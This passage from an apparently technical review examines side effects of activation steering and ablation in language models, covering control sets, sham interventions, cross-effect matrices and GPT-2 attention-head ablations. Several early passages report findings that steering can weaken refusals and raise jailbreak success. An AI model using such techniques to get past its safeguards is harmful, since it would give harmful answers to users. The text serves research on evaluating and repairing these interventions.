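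*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in sensitivity for vectors that steer traits other than refusal. The rate of unsafe answers typically changed by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests, but often rose by more than 30 under simple jailbreaks. Some vectors made the models safer. In five of the six models, the further a vector pointed away from the model's refusal direction, the more it tended to increase unsafe answers under one type of jailbreak (correlations of −0.92 to −0.95). The smallest model showed no such relation.

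Goyal and Daumé did not run a sham intervention, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lost robustness came from the over-refusal direction and how much came simply from disturbing the activations. A sham would be useful here because *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in random directions could also make models comply with harmful requests they had refused.

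*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes a sham of this kind in its test of a defence that steers a model towards refusal when a detector fires. The model's refusal direction controlled refusal, but a random direction matched in scale did not. The paper also tests harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak, a combination missing from Goyal and Daumé's design. At first the detector fired on 78% of them, so it was largely reacting to the jailbreak text. After difficult harmless examples were added, it fired on none. For steering that reduces refusals, the same prompts would show whether the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests when both are inside a jailbreak.

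### The same failure without an attacker

Goyal and Daumé's second case concerns faithfulness hallucinations, in which a model ignores the text it was given and answers from memory. This is a problem for systems that look up documents before answering, because the documents may be more recent than the model's training data.

In one of their examples, the question is who won the 1994 NCAA college basketball championship. The answer in the model's training data is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but an altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils, so the answer faithful to the passage is Duke. Steering aims to make such answers more common. The general checks are the same as before. For control specificity, the model gets the question with no passage and should still answer Arkansas. For robust specificity, it gets a passage about Kentucky winning in 1996, which is on the same subject but doesn't answer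 the question, so it should again answer Arkansas.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering with DiffMean.

| Model | Altered passage (target) | MMLU | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 55 → 62 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 62 → 60 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 49 → 44 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
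| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 29 → 24 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

The other four methods gave the same overall pattern. Accuracy without a passage changed by at most seven points in any combination, but accuracy with an irrelevant passage fell in all 20, by 10 to 25 points. The general checks had exceptions, such as SSV on Llama-3.1-8B, which cut MMLU accuracy by 27 points.

The losses are hard to compare between models because three of them had low accuracy to begin with. Gemma's accuracy fell by 13 points, compared with 21 for Llama-3.1-8B, but this left Gemma with almost no correct answers. The losses probably occurred because the training examples rewarded taking the answer from the passage, and none included a passage the model should disregard.

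### Are jailbreaks a fair control?

Someone could object that jailbreaks are a separate threat and don't belong in a control set, because people write them to make models fail and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 55 on them before any steering. On this view, the results reflect a weakness the model already had, and the remedy is a better defence against attacks, such as an input filter.

The comparison with the unsteered model already accounts for that weakness. Both versions of the model received the same prompts, and the jailbreak texts came from an existing collection, so nobody had adapted them to the steering. The comparison therefore attributes to steering only the further 28 points Llama lost with DiffMean, not the 45 points already missing from its original score. Steering was meant to make the model answer harmless requests, so a harmful request is just as far outside the intended target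 with a jailbreak as without one. The jailbreak prompts also test the refusals that barely held without steering, which steering was most likely to damage.

The attacker also doesn't need access to the steering. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering vectors a developer had learned from harmless data could make a model less safe against users who had no control over the steering. The basketball example involves no attacker. A search system can easily return a passage about the wrong year, and steering made the models much more likely to be misled by it.

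The objection is stronger when an attack adapts to each model. If a program keeps rewriting a request until it succeeds, the steered and unsteered models receive different inputs, and the result measures how hard each one is to jailbreak. A developer should know that before releasing a model, but it isn't a comparison on a fixed control set. Even with fixed prompts, 25 jailbreak texts are not a representative sample of what users type, so the 28-point fall is good evidence of damage but doesn't reliably show how often people would get harmful answers.

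### Gaps in the tests of repaired vectors

Several methods from 2026 try to remove such side effects. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn a direction to subtract from a steering vector so that the model again refuses harmful requests, while preserving the intended effect and avoiding new over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with the original vectors raised the average success rate of attacks from 24.5% to 35.0%, and steering with the repaired vectors lowered it to 15.7%. The tests included three kinds of attack that they had not used to find the direction. But the vectors steered traits such as power-seeking, for which a change in refusal is only a side effect. A vector against over-refusal is meant to change refusal, so its useful and harmful parts may be harder to separate.

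In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) worked on the reverse problem, making a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. An ordinary refusal vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. Their repaired vector raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, but it lost about three quarters of the safety gain, with compliance with harmful requests back up to 27.5%. All the harmful requests were plain, so the test can't show how either vector affects resistance to jailbreaks.

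*LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's weights so that its decision to answer depends on its internal judgement of whether a request is safe. The paper reports that adjusted models answer fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. However, its main tests use only harmful requests that the original models answered and harmless requests that they refused. On such requests, a changed model can improve but has almost no room to get worse. The tests would therefore be very unlikely to reveal whether the method also made a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

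## Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

The tests of refusal steering covered side effects that researchers had expected, such as worse mathematics or unsafe answers. They wouldn't detect it if a steering vector also made a model ask fewer clarifying questions or flatter its users more. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 chatbot behaviours, from giving examples to detecting harmful intent. They steered the behaviours one at a time and measured all the others each time, so every behaviour served as a control for the rest. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

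### Estimating one side effect

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added the vector at a middle layer and set its strength relative to the typical length of the activations there, so at a strength of 0.02 the added vector is 2% as long as a typical activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends this kind of scaling because activations are longer in larger models, which makes raw strengths hard to compare.

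They kept a vector only if it moved its target behaviour in the intended direction. They then found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model's text stayed coherent. At five strengths within that range, the model wrote four answers to each of 96 prompts, which included ambiguous requests, coding problems and borderline-harmful questions. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

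For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores of behaviour *j* at the different strengths of vector *i*. The average slope over all prompts is *M*ᵢⱼ, and the reported side effect is

Δᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢ*M*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢ is the width of the vector's range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the empathy vector has a range from −0.02 to 0.02, and that the average score for initiative rises steadily from 1.8 at one end to 2.2 at the other. The slope is 10 points per unit of strength, the width is 0.04, and the side effect of empathy on initiative is 0.4 points.

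A slope misses damage that occurs in both directions. If answers got worse whether the vector was added or subtracted, the scores would form a hump, and the best straight line through a symmetrical hump is flat. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found a small but real amount. They had also excluded any strength that visibly degraded the text. The matrix therefore shows well which behaviours a vector shifts, but it could miss general harm to the model.

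### Thousands of tests at once

On Gemma-3-4B, 52 vectors worked, and each could affect 66 other behaviours, which makes 3,432 possible side effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about 172 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

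*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × *k*/*m*,

and accepts that result and all those before it. The aim is to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%. On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 results passed, so the effective threshold was about 0.016, and perhaps 56 of the 1,124 are false.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Side effects tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
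| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size, when significant | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A typical vector thus changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its own. In the largest side effect on Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly when it declined a request also increased its unrequested suggestions by 1.09 points. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half and rebuilt the matrix from each half, the 100 largest side effects had the same sign in both at least 99% of the time.

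Some of these side effects may be part of the intended change. Steering towards minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92 points, and a minimal answer has little room for examples. Ong and colleagues looked for such conflicts by finding pairs of behaviours that almost never occurred together in unsteered text. These pairs were no more common among the significant side effects than among all the pairs they tested, so built-in conflicts don't explain the high rate of side effects. The check doesn't cover behaviours that overlap by definition, such as explaining code and documenting it.

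### Random directions

As a sham intervention, Ong and colleagues steered in a random direction at 7.5 times the calibrated strength, and scores moved by only about 0.007 points. The median side effect of the real interventions was 0.20 points, but that figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes only side effects that passed the significance test, which could seldom detect a shift smaller than about 0.10. The sham also covered only six cells of the matrix with one random seed. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the size of the disturbance alone caused the side effects.

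However, a random direction may have little effect on the later layers, so *How Far Can You Steer?* added a stricter sham to its scrambled-label test. It matched random directions to the real vector by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts, measured by KL divergence, succeeding in 94.7% of attempts. These directions also left the target behaviour almost unchanged, while the real vectors moved it by 0.124 on average. This is strong evidence that the intended effect depends on the direction. Applying the same sham to the cross-effect matrix would show whether an equally disruptive random direction also makes a model more or less talkative.

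That possibility matters because much of the matrix reflects talkativeness. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of its variance on all three models. At one end of the pattern, steering increases initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together; at the other, it makes answers short and punchy. The pattern remained dominant after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length could predict, so it isn't simply the result of the judge giving long answers higher scores. In unsteered answers, the largest shared pattern among the same 67 scores explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance, so the scoring questions aren't just 67 versions of one question.

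Ten controls chosen from the behaviours on this list most closely tied to how much the model writes would therefore mostly measure the same side effect. But other patterns contributed more than this one to about half of the significant side effects, and they accounted for most of the effect on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models. A control set therefore also needs behaviours that have little to do with how much the model writes.

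### Why similarity between vectors is a poor guide

Comparing steering vectors by cosine similarity takes little compute and can help predict side effects, but it can't show when those effects differ by direction. If the vectors for two behaviours have a high cosine similarity, steering towards either one should increase the other. In practice, the effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer probably mentions its own weak points, while a model pushed to express doubt may hedge instead of going into detail.

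In 18 to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* also found asymmetric effects among refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Asymmetry is only part of the problem with cosine similarity. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure can get only one of them right. The best possible symmetric measure could still predict 87 to 91% of the signs across all the pairs. But the best variant of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviours it had not been fitted to. The angles between vectors evidently contain little information about side effects, even symmetric ones.

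A common safety check is to compare a steering vector with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the vector's effect on refusal. They measured how strictly models refused borderline requests, without jailbreaks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found strong correlations between the similarity and unsafe answers under one type of jailbreak. The check could therefore be useful for one outcome and useless for the other.

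### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' alternative follows the steering vector through the network. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fit a linear map *W* that predicts the activations four or five layers further on from those at the steered layer. They also train a probe *r*ⱼ, a simple linear model that estimates how strongly behaviour *j* is present from the later activations. The forecast is

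⟨*Wv*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ⟩,

the overlap between the transported steering vector and the probe. Swapping the two behaviours changes the forecast, because one behaviour enters as a vector and the other as a probe.

They tested the method on behaviours whose side effects had been held out. For the largest tenth of its forecasts, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. However, plain cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own largest forecasts, and the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from chance. The new method has a clearer advantage in ranking all of a vector's side effects, and it also works for behaviours that nobody can steer.

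The forecast can't replace measurement. The cases it flagged included only 18 to 23% of the largest actual side effects, compared with about 10% expected from random flagging. Picking the behaviours that had moved most under other vectors, without considering the vector being used, was a better way to find the largest side effects. Of the top five picked this way, 42 to 54% were among the largest side effects, against 25 to 34% for the forecast. A sensible control set for steering would therefore always include the behaviours that move easily, plus a few more suggested by the forecast.

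All of these results depend on the judge. Its scores agreed closely with those of a second model from a different family (rank correlation 0.93), but agreement with human ratings was more mixed. One author rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and only four, including harmful-intent detection and empathy, reached the agreement threshold set in advance.

### Entanglement across safety tests

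Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used established safety tests instead of one judge for everything. The benchmark's latest version (2026) has 18 datasets in nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tried to suppress refusals of harmful requests and to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and each time measured the other areas as controls.

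They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so effectiveness is 25%. Side effects go into a separate measure, entanglement:

*E* = √[average of (*y*′ − *y*)²],

where *y* and *y*′ are the scores before and after steering, and the average runs over all datasets outside the target area. If two of four control scores rise and fall by 10 points and the others stay put, the average change is zero but entanglement is about 7 points. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses. It also means that chance changes in the answers add to entanglement instead of averaging out, so even a harmless intervention could score above zero.

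Siu and colleagues don't divide these changes by the original scores, because doing so would make a one-point change look very large in any area where the model started close to zero.

Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2% whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour score worsened by 76%. Reasoning tests, the usual far control set, would have missed almost all of these changes.

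Some changes are not clearly better or worse. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%. Researchers measuring deterioration would have to ignore these shifts or decide which political leaning counts as worse. If they measure entanglement instead, they can record that a vector meant to improve factual accuracy also changed the model's political answers, without judging the direction.

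Entanglement depended heavily on how Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength. Their standard procedure rejects any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small KL divergence. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. They also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target, much as SERAC applies an edit only to relevant questions. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and had about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked less well for bias because the test questions looked too much like ordinary instructions, so the method applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

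*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) found another problem with bias steering. In pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The paper warns that aggregate scores hide this difference. For example, a score that penalises both stereotyped and irrelevant answers could improve after steering even if stereotypes were as common as before. Raedler, Li and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning pushes activations for different behaviours closer together. Whatever the cause, a vector's specificity in a pretrained model is weak evidence that it will be specific in a chatbot fine-tuned from that model.

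### Comparing methods at many strengths

Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement to summarise the balance between benefits and side effects. This ratio can make weak interventions look better than they are. On Qwen, a method called LAT scored 8.37 when steering bias, and DIM, which ablates a DiffMean vector, scored 4.62 when suppressing refusal. Yet no bias intervention closed as much as 20% of the gap, while DIM closed more than half of it for refusal. LAT may be more precise, or DIM might look just as precise at a lower dose.

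It is fairer to compare methods over a range of strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called SteerScope, which covers 23 methods: 19 forms of activation steering, two of prompting and two of further training. The task is to work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. Most of the steering methods are run at 14 strengths.

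SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is efficacy, for which GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness, bias and safety. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. At each strength *α*, the composite side effect is

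*S*(*α*) = (1/11) Σ [*y*ⱼ(0) − *y*ⱼ(*α*)] / *R*ⱼ,

where *y*ⱼ is a score on which higher is better and *R*ⱼ is the length of its scale. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on the two-point scale, for instance, counts as 0.10. Unlike entanglement, the composite lets improvements offset losses.

Plotting *S* against efficacy gives a curve for each adjustable method. Most of these curves rise, so side effects generally increase as the concept appears more strongly in the output. Weak steering sometimes improved the control scores slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, some of the gains in general knowledge vanished or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. Those gains therefore depended on the direction of steering, which fits the signed side effects in the cross-effect matrix.

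Yang and colleagues also ran a sham, which they built like DiffMean but with shuffled labels for which answers contained the concept. The table compares it with several real methods on 50 of the concepts, using English instructions. Relevance and fluency are on the two-point scale, and each method runs at the strength that gave it the best overall score.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
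|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The sham's failure to express the concept shows that DiffMean's modest efficacy depends on the labels. The sham's low side effects are less informative because of how the steering strength is chosen. The selection rule rewards concept expression and penalises lost relevance and fluency. Since the sham can't express the concept at any strength, the rule tends to select a strength at which it does little harm. Comparing the sham with DiffMean at equal strength, or at equal disruption of unrelated text, would better test where the side effects come from.

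### Prompting as a baseline

The first row of the table shows prompting, the simplest way to get a concept into an answer. For each concept, another language model writes a short instruction, which Yang and colleagues put before the user's question. Prompting is supposed to work, so it is more like the established drug in a trial of a new one than a sham treatment. It helps separate losses caused by the method from losses caused by the goal. An answer about cooking that must also mention astronomy will stray from the question whatever method is used. SteerScope's instructions even call for including the concept where it seems out of context, so some loss of relevance is part of the target.

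No activation steering method, at any strength or on either model, had both higher efficacy and a smaller composite side effect than prompting. A steering method could still be better than prompting on one of the two measures. Suppose prompting has an efficacy of 1.0 and a side effect of 0.05. A steering method at 1.1 and 0.04 would be better on both measures, and Yang and colleagues found no such case. A method at 1.3 and 0.12 would have higher efficacy but a larger side effect, so the choice would depend on how much the extra efficacy is worth.

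A-PSR, which adds a learned vector at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, is in that position. At its selected strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It beat prompting on both models on the score that combines only concept expression, relevance and fluency. By a rough calculation from the table, relevance and fluency account for about a ninth of its composite side effect on the 9B model. Most of the side effect was in knowledge, reasoning, bias and safety, which the narrower score leaves out.

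This may explain why *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which introduced A-PSR, reached a more favourable conclusion. The best version beat prompting at making models show a requested trait on all three models in one experiment and on three of four in another. The first experiment also considered the coherence of the answers, but this is a much narrower control than SteerScope's eleven.

The composite weights all eleven metrics equally, which is an arbitrary choice. To test whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When they drew weights evenly from all possible combinations, no other method did so in at least 99.8% of draws. When a few metrics received most of the weight, that share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. The result therefore doesn't depend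 much on equal weighting, although someone who cares about only one or two metrics could reasonably prefer steering.

The choice of models and layers is a more serious limitation. Both models are from the Gemma-2 family, and every single-layer method was applied at layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger one. Three of the methods were designed for or previously tested at that layer, but others might do better elsewhere. The choice of layer doesn't affect A-PSR, which acts on all layers.

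The task also suits prompting, because chatbots are trained to follow instructions and "mention this topic" is an easy one. Prompting might do much worse at making a model refuse fewer harmless requests or stop relying on outdated facts. The control tests may also favour prompting, because five of the eleven metrics compare the probabilities of fixed answer options. An instruction to mention astronomy could spoil a written answer to a history question without changing the model's choice between A and B.

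### Language and duration

SteerScope's cross-language test suggests that English controls understate the side effects of steering. Yang and colleagues built the interventions as before and gave the 2B model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods expressed the concept about as well as in English. But of the 13 methods with a substantial effect, 11 lost more relevance than in English and nine lost more fluency. DiffMean's fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58, while prompting's stayed below 0.02. A developer with users in several languages would need control sets in those languages, even if the steering appears to carry over.

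The duration of steering also matters, as well as its strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) varied how long steering lasted on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, and measured resistance to harmful requests and general ability. For each duration, it chose the strength that gave the most resistance while keeping at least 80% of the model's original ability score. Steering only the start of the answer kept most of the effect of steering throughout and preserved more general ability. In one example, with steering applied only to the last token of the prompt, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and continued the refusal. A vector that looks imprecise when applied to a whole answer may therefore do much less damage if steering stops once the answer has begun.

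## Removing attention heads from GPT-2: random heads and an unusable control task

The unlearning, editing and steering experiments aimed to change how a model behaves. Researchers also remove parts of a network to find out what those parts do. In these experiments, sham interventions matter at least as much as control sets, because a model that gets worse at a task without five chosen components might have got just as much worse without five others.

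In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang studied this problem on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Huang selected the five attention heads that mattered most for a copying task, compared them with random heads, and used simple arithmetic as the control task. Huang found that an easy way to code the ablation doesn't remove a head at all, and that the control task was unusable because GPT-2 small can't do arithmetic.

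### Removing one head

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. At every position in a text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average information from those positions, and produces a list of 64 numbers. The layer joins its 12 lists into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. The result is a sum with one term for each head, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains. Leaving out a constant, it is

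*z*₁*W*₁ + *z*₂*W*₂ + … + *z*₁₂*W*₁₂,

where *z*₁ is the first head's list and *W*₁ is the part of the matrix that multiplies it. Setting *z*₁ to zero removes the first head's term and leaves the other eleven alone.

Huang audited an existing ablation program and found that it zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after the output projection, when each number already mixes contributions from all 12 heads. Suppose a layer has only two heads, which produce 2 and 5, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, 7 and −3. Removing the first head properly gives 5 and −5. Zeroing the first output instead gives 0 and −3, which removes part of the second head's contribution and leaves part of the first's.

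On the copying task, the effects measured by the faulty method barely correlated with those measured by the correct one (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would also share none about 84% of the time, so the faulty ranking was roughly as informative as a random one. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001.

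A sham intervention probably wouldn't catch this mistake. The same faulty code would zero other slices of the output, and since some slices presumably matter more than others, the top five could still have a larger effect than random ones. Huang tested the code directly and confirmed that the correct version zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards.

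### A control task at 0%

Each prompt in the copying task consists of four random words, a full stop, and the first three words again. The right answer to "river apple chair moon. river apple chair", for example, is "moon". In the arithmetic task, the model adds two numbers between 1 and 20. Before any ablation, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of 200 copying questions right and none of 200 sums.

Accuracy on the sums therefore couldn't fall, whatever Huang removed. Judged by accuracy alone, any ablation that harmed copying would have looked specific to copying. The GSM8K test in the refusal-steering experiment was likewise useless because Gemma scored 0 on it. The copying score has a milder problem at the top of its scale. It counts an answer as right if it is the model's first choice, so the model can become much less confident without its score falling.

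Huang therefore used log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, measured in nats. The average was −0.83 nats on copying (a probability of about 44%) and −7.44 nats on arithmetic (about 0.06%). A drop from 0.06% to 0.04% lowers the log-probability by 0.4 nats without changing any answers.

This makes the arithmetic score sensitive to damage, but not a good test of arithmetic. The sums can only take 39 values, so guessing evenly among them would give the right one a probability of 2.6%. GPT-2 gives it a far lower probability. A change in that log-probability can show that an ablation disturbed the model, but it is weak evidence that the ablation damaged an ability to add. A better control would be a task the model can do, with accuracy well above 0% and well below 100%. Huang did not try a second control task.

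### A thousand draws of random heads

Huang split the 200 copying examples into two halves before measuring any head's effect. On the discovery half, Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and selected the five with the largest losses. The largest of many measured effects tend to be overestimates, because the selection favours heads whose removal did unusual harm on those examples. The second half, the held-out data, gives an estimate without this bias. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly differed between the halves (rank correlation 0.974). But both halves use the same template and word pool, so the agreement doesn't show that the heads matter for other kinds of copying.

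On the held-out examples, removing one of the five selected heads raised the model's loss by 0.412 nats on average, enough to lower a probability from 44% to 29%. Huang removed the heads only one at a time, so the effect of removing all five together could be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

The experiment had two sham controls, each with 1,000 draws of five heads. One drew from all 144 heads. The other excluded the selected heads but matched them by layer, drawing three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. The average loss was 0.029 nats for the random heads and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones. The draws reused the effects already measured for each head, so they required no further runs of the model.

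The Monte Carlo p-value estimates how often a sham would do at least as well as the real selection. If *k* of *B* draws match or exceed it,

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real selection as one of the draws, so *p* cannot be zero. No draw of either kind reached 0.412 nats, so *p* was 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give.

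### Specific to copying, or important for everything?

This comparison shows that the selected heads matter more for copying than random heads do. They could still matter just as much for other tasks, because removing a head that the whole model depends on would hurt performance on any task more than removing random heads. To test specificity, Huang subtracted the loss on arithmetic from the loss on copying and compared the result with the same difference for random heads. All losses in the table are in nats.

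| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying loss, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Copying loss, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Copying loss, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic loss, selected heads | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Copying minus arithmetic, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for this difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

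In GPT-2 small, removing the selected heads affected arithmetic about two thirds as much as it affected copying. About 77 of the 1,000 random draws had a difference between the tasks of at least 0.139 nats (*p* = 0.078). Huang then ran one larger test with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result. Removing the selected heads again affected copying more than either sham did (*p* = 0.001 for each), but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 273 draws had a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.274). The larger test should be more accurate, so there is little reason to think these heads are specific to copying.

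DistilGPT2's heads easily passed the specificity test, but the model got every sum wrong, so the result shows only that removing the heads had little effect on its poor predictions. A working control task might have produced a different result. Another option is a stricter sham that removes heads selected in the same way for a different task.

### Zeroing a signal that never changes

Removing selected components can harm the target task more than removing random ones, even when the selected components carry no information specific to a question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. But replacing the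 selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed the preference by about 1% at most, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The preference depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal carried information about particular capitals.

The replacement test can also give the opposite result. In the larger Qwen3-1.7B, on two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, replacing the neurons' values with those from another question did about as much damage as setting them to zero. Those neurons evidently depended on what the question was about.

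Huang only zeroed heads and acknowledges that replacing a head's output with its average would be a natural further check. The choice can change the conclusion, as in a case described in the forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, where the two methods identified different heads as the cause of the same internal feature.

### What a sham should match

Matching shams by layer helps, but Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how much variation remains. They studied sets of 100 heads that attend to relevant parts of an image in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, and tested each set in two ways. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image. Steering forces them to attend to one cell of a four-picture grid, and the score is the right answer's probability when steering towards the right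 cell minus its probability when steering towards a wrong one.

In the masking test, the best set lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.13, while the average change across 250 layer-matched random sets was almost zero. In the steering test, the same set scored 0.148 and its random sets averaged 0.147, but individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. If Kadir and Sonntag had drawn only one random set, they could have concluded that the selected heads steered the model far better or far worse than random ones.

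The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 draws, it can't go below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads, and correcting for that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. No result could therefore have been significant with 20 draws. With 250 draws, the lowest possible value after correction is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Many studies still use only one random draw. *DV-Lens* (2026) intervened on selected columns of models' weight matrices and, as a control, on random columns of similar length. The success rate was 30.8% for the selected columns and 3.1% for the random ones, and a few more draws would probably not close that gap. The difference is much smaller in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which removes heads to stop models from being misled by words written in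 an image. On the easy and medium questions, random heads from the same layers did about as well as the selected ones. On the hard questions, the selected heads led by 28 correct answers out of 3,166, and one draw isn't enough to tell whether that lead is more than chance.

Researchers also match the size of the sham to the real intervention when they intervene on smaller units. Many use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a large number of features, each with its own direction. When removing several features at once, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the sham until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the real features.

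A matching criterion can also have no effect. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) chooses control features by matching average activation and decoder norm, which is the length of a feature's direction. But its training fixes every direction at length 1, so matching on decoder norm doesn't exclude any features.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, show that the choice of sham matters a great deal. They trained three language models on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, then tried to stop each model from revealing these details by steering against one feature at a time. Testing three layers in each model and four kinds of detail gave 36 cases. In 17 of them, the log-probability of the private detail fell by at least 0.3 nats, which would usually count as success.

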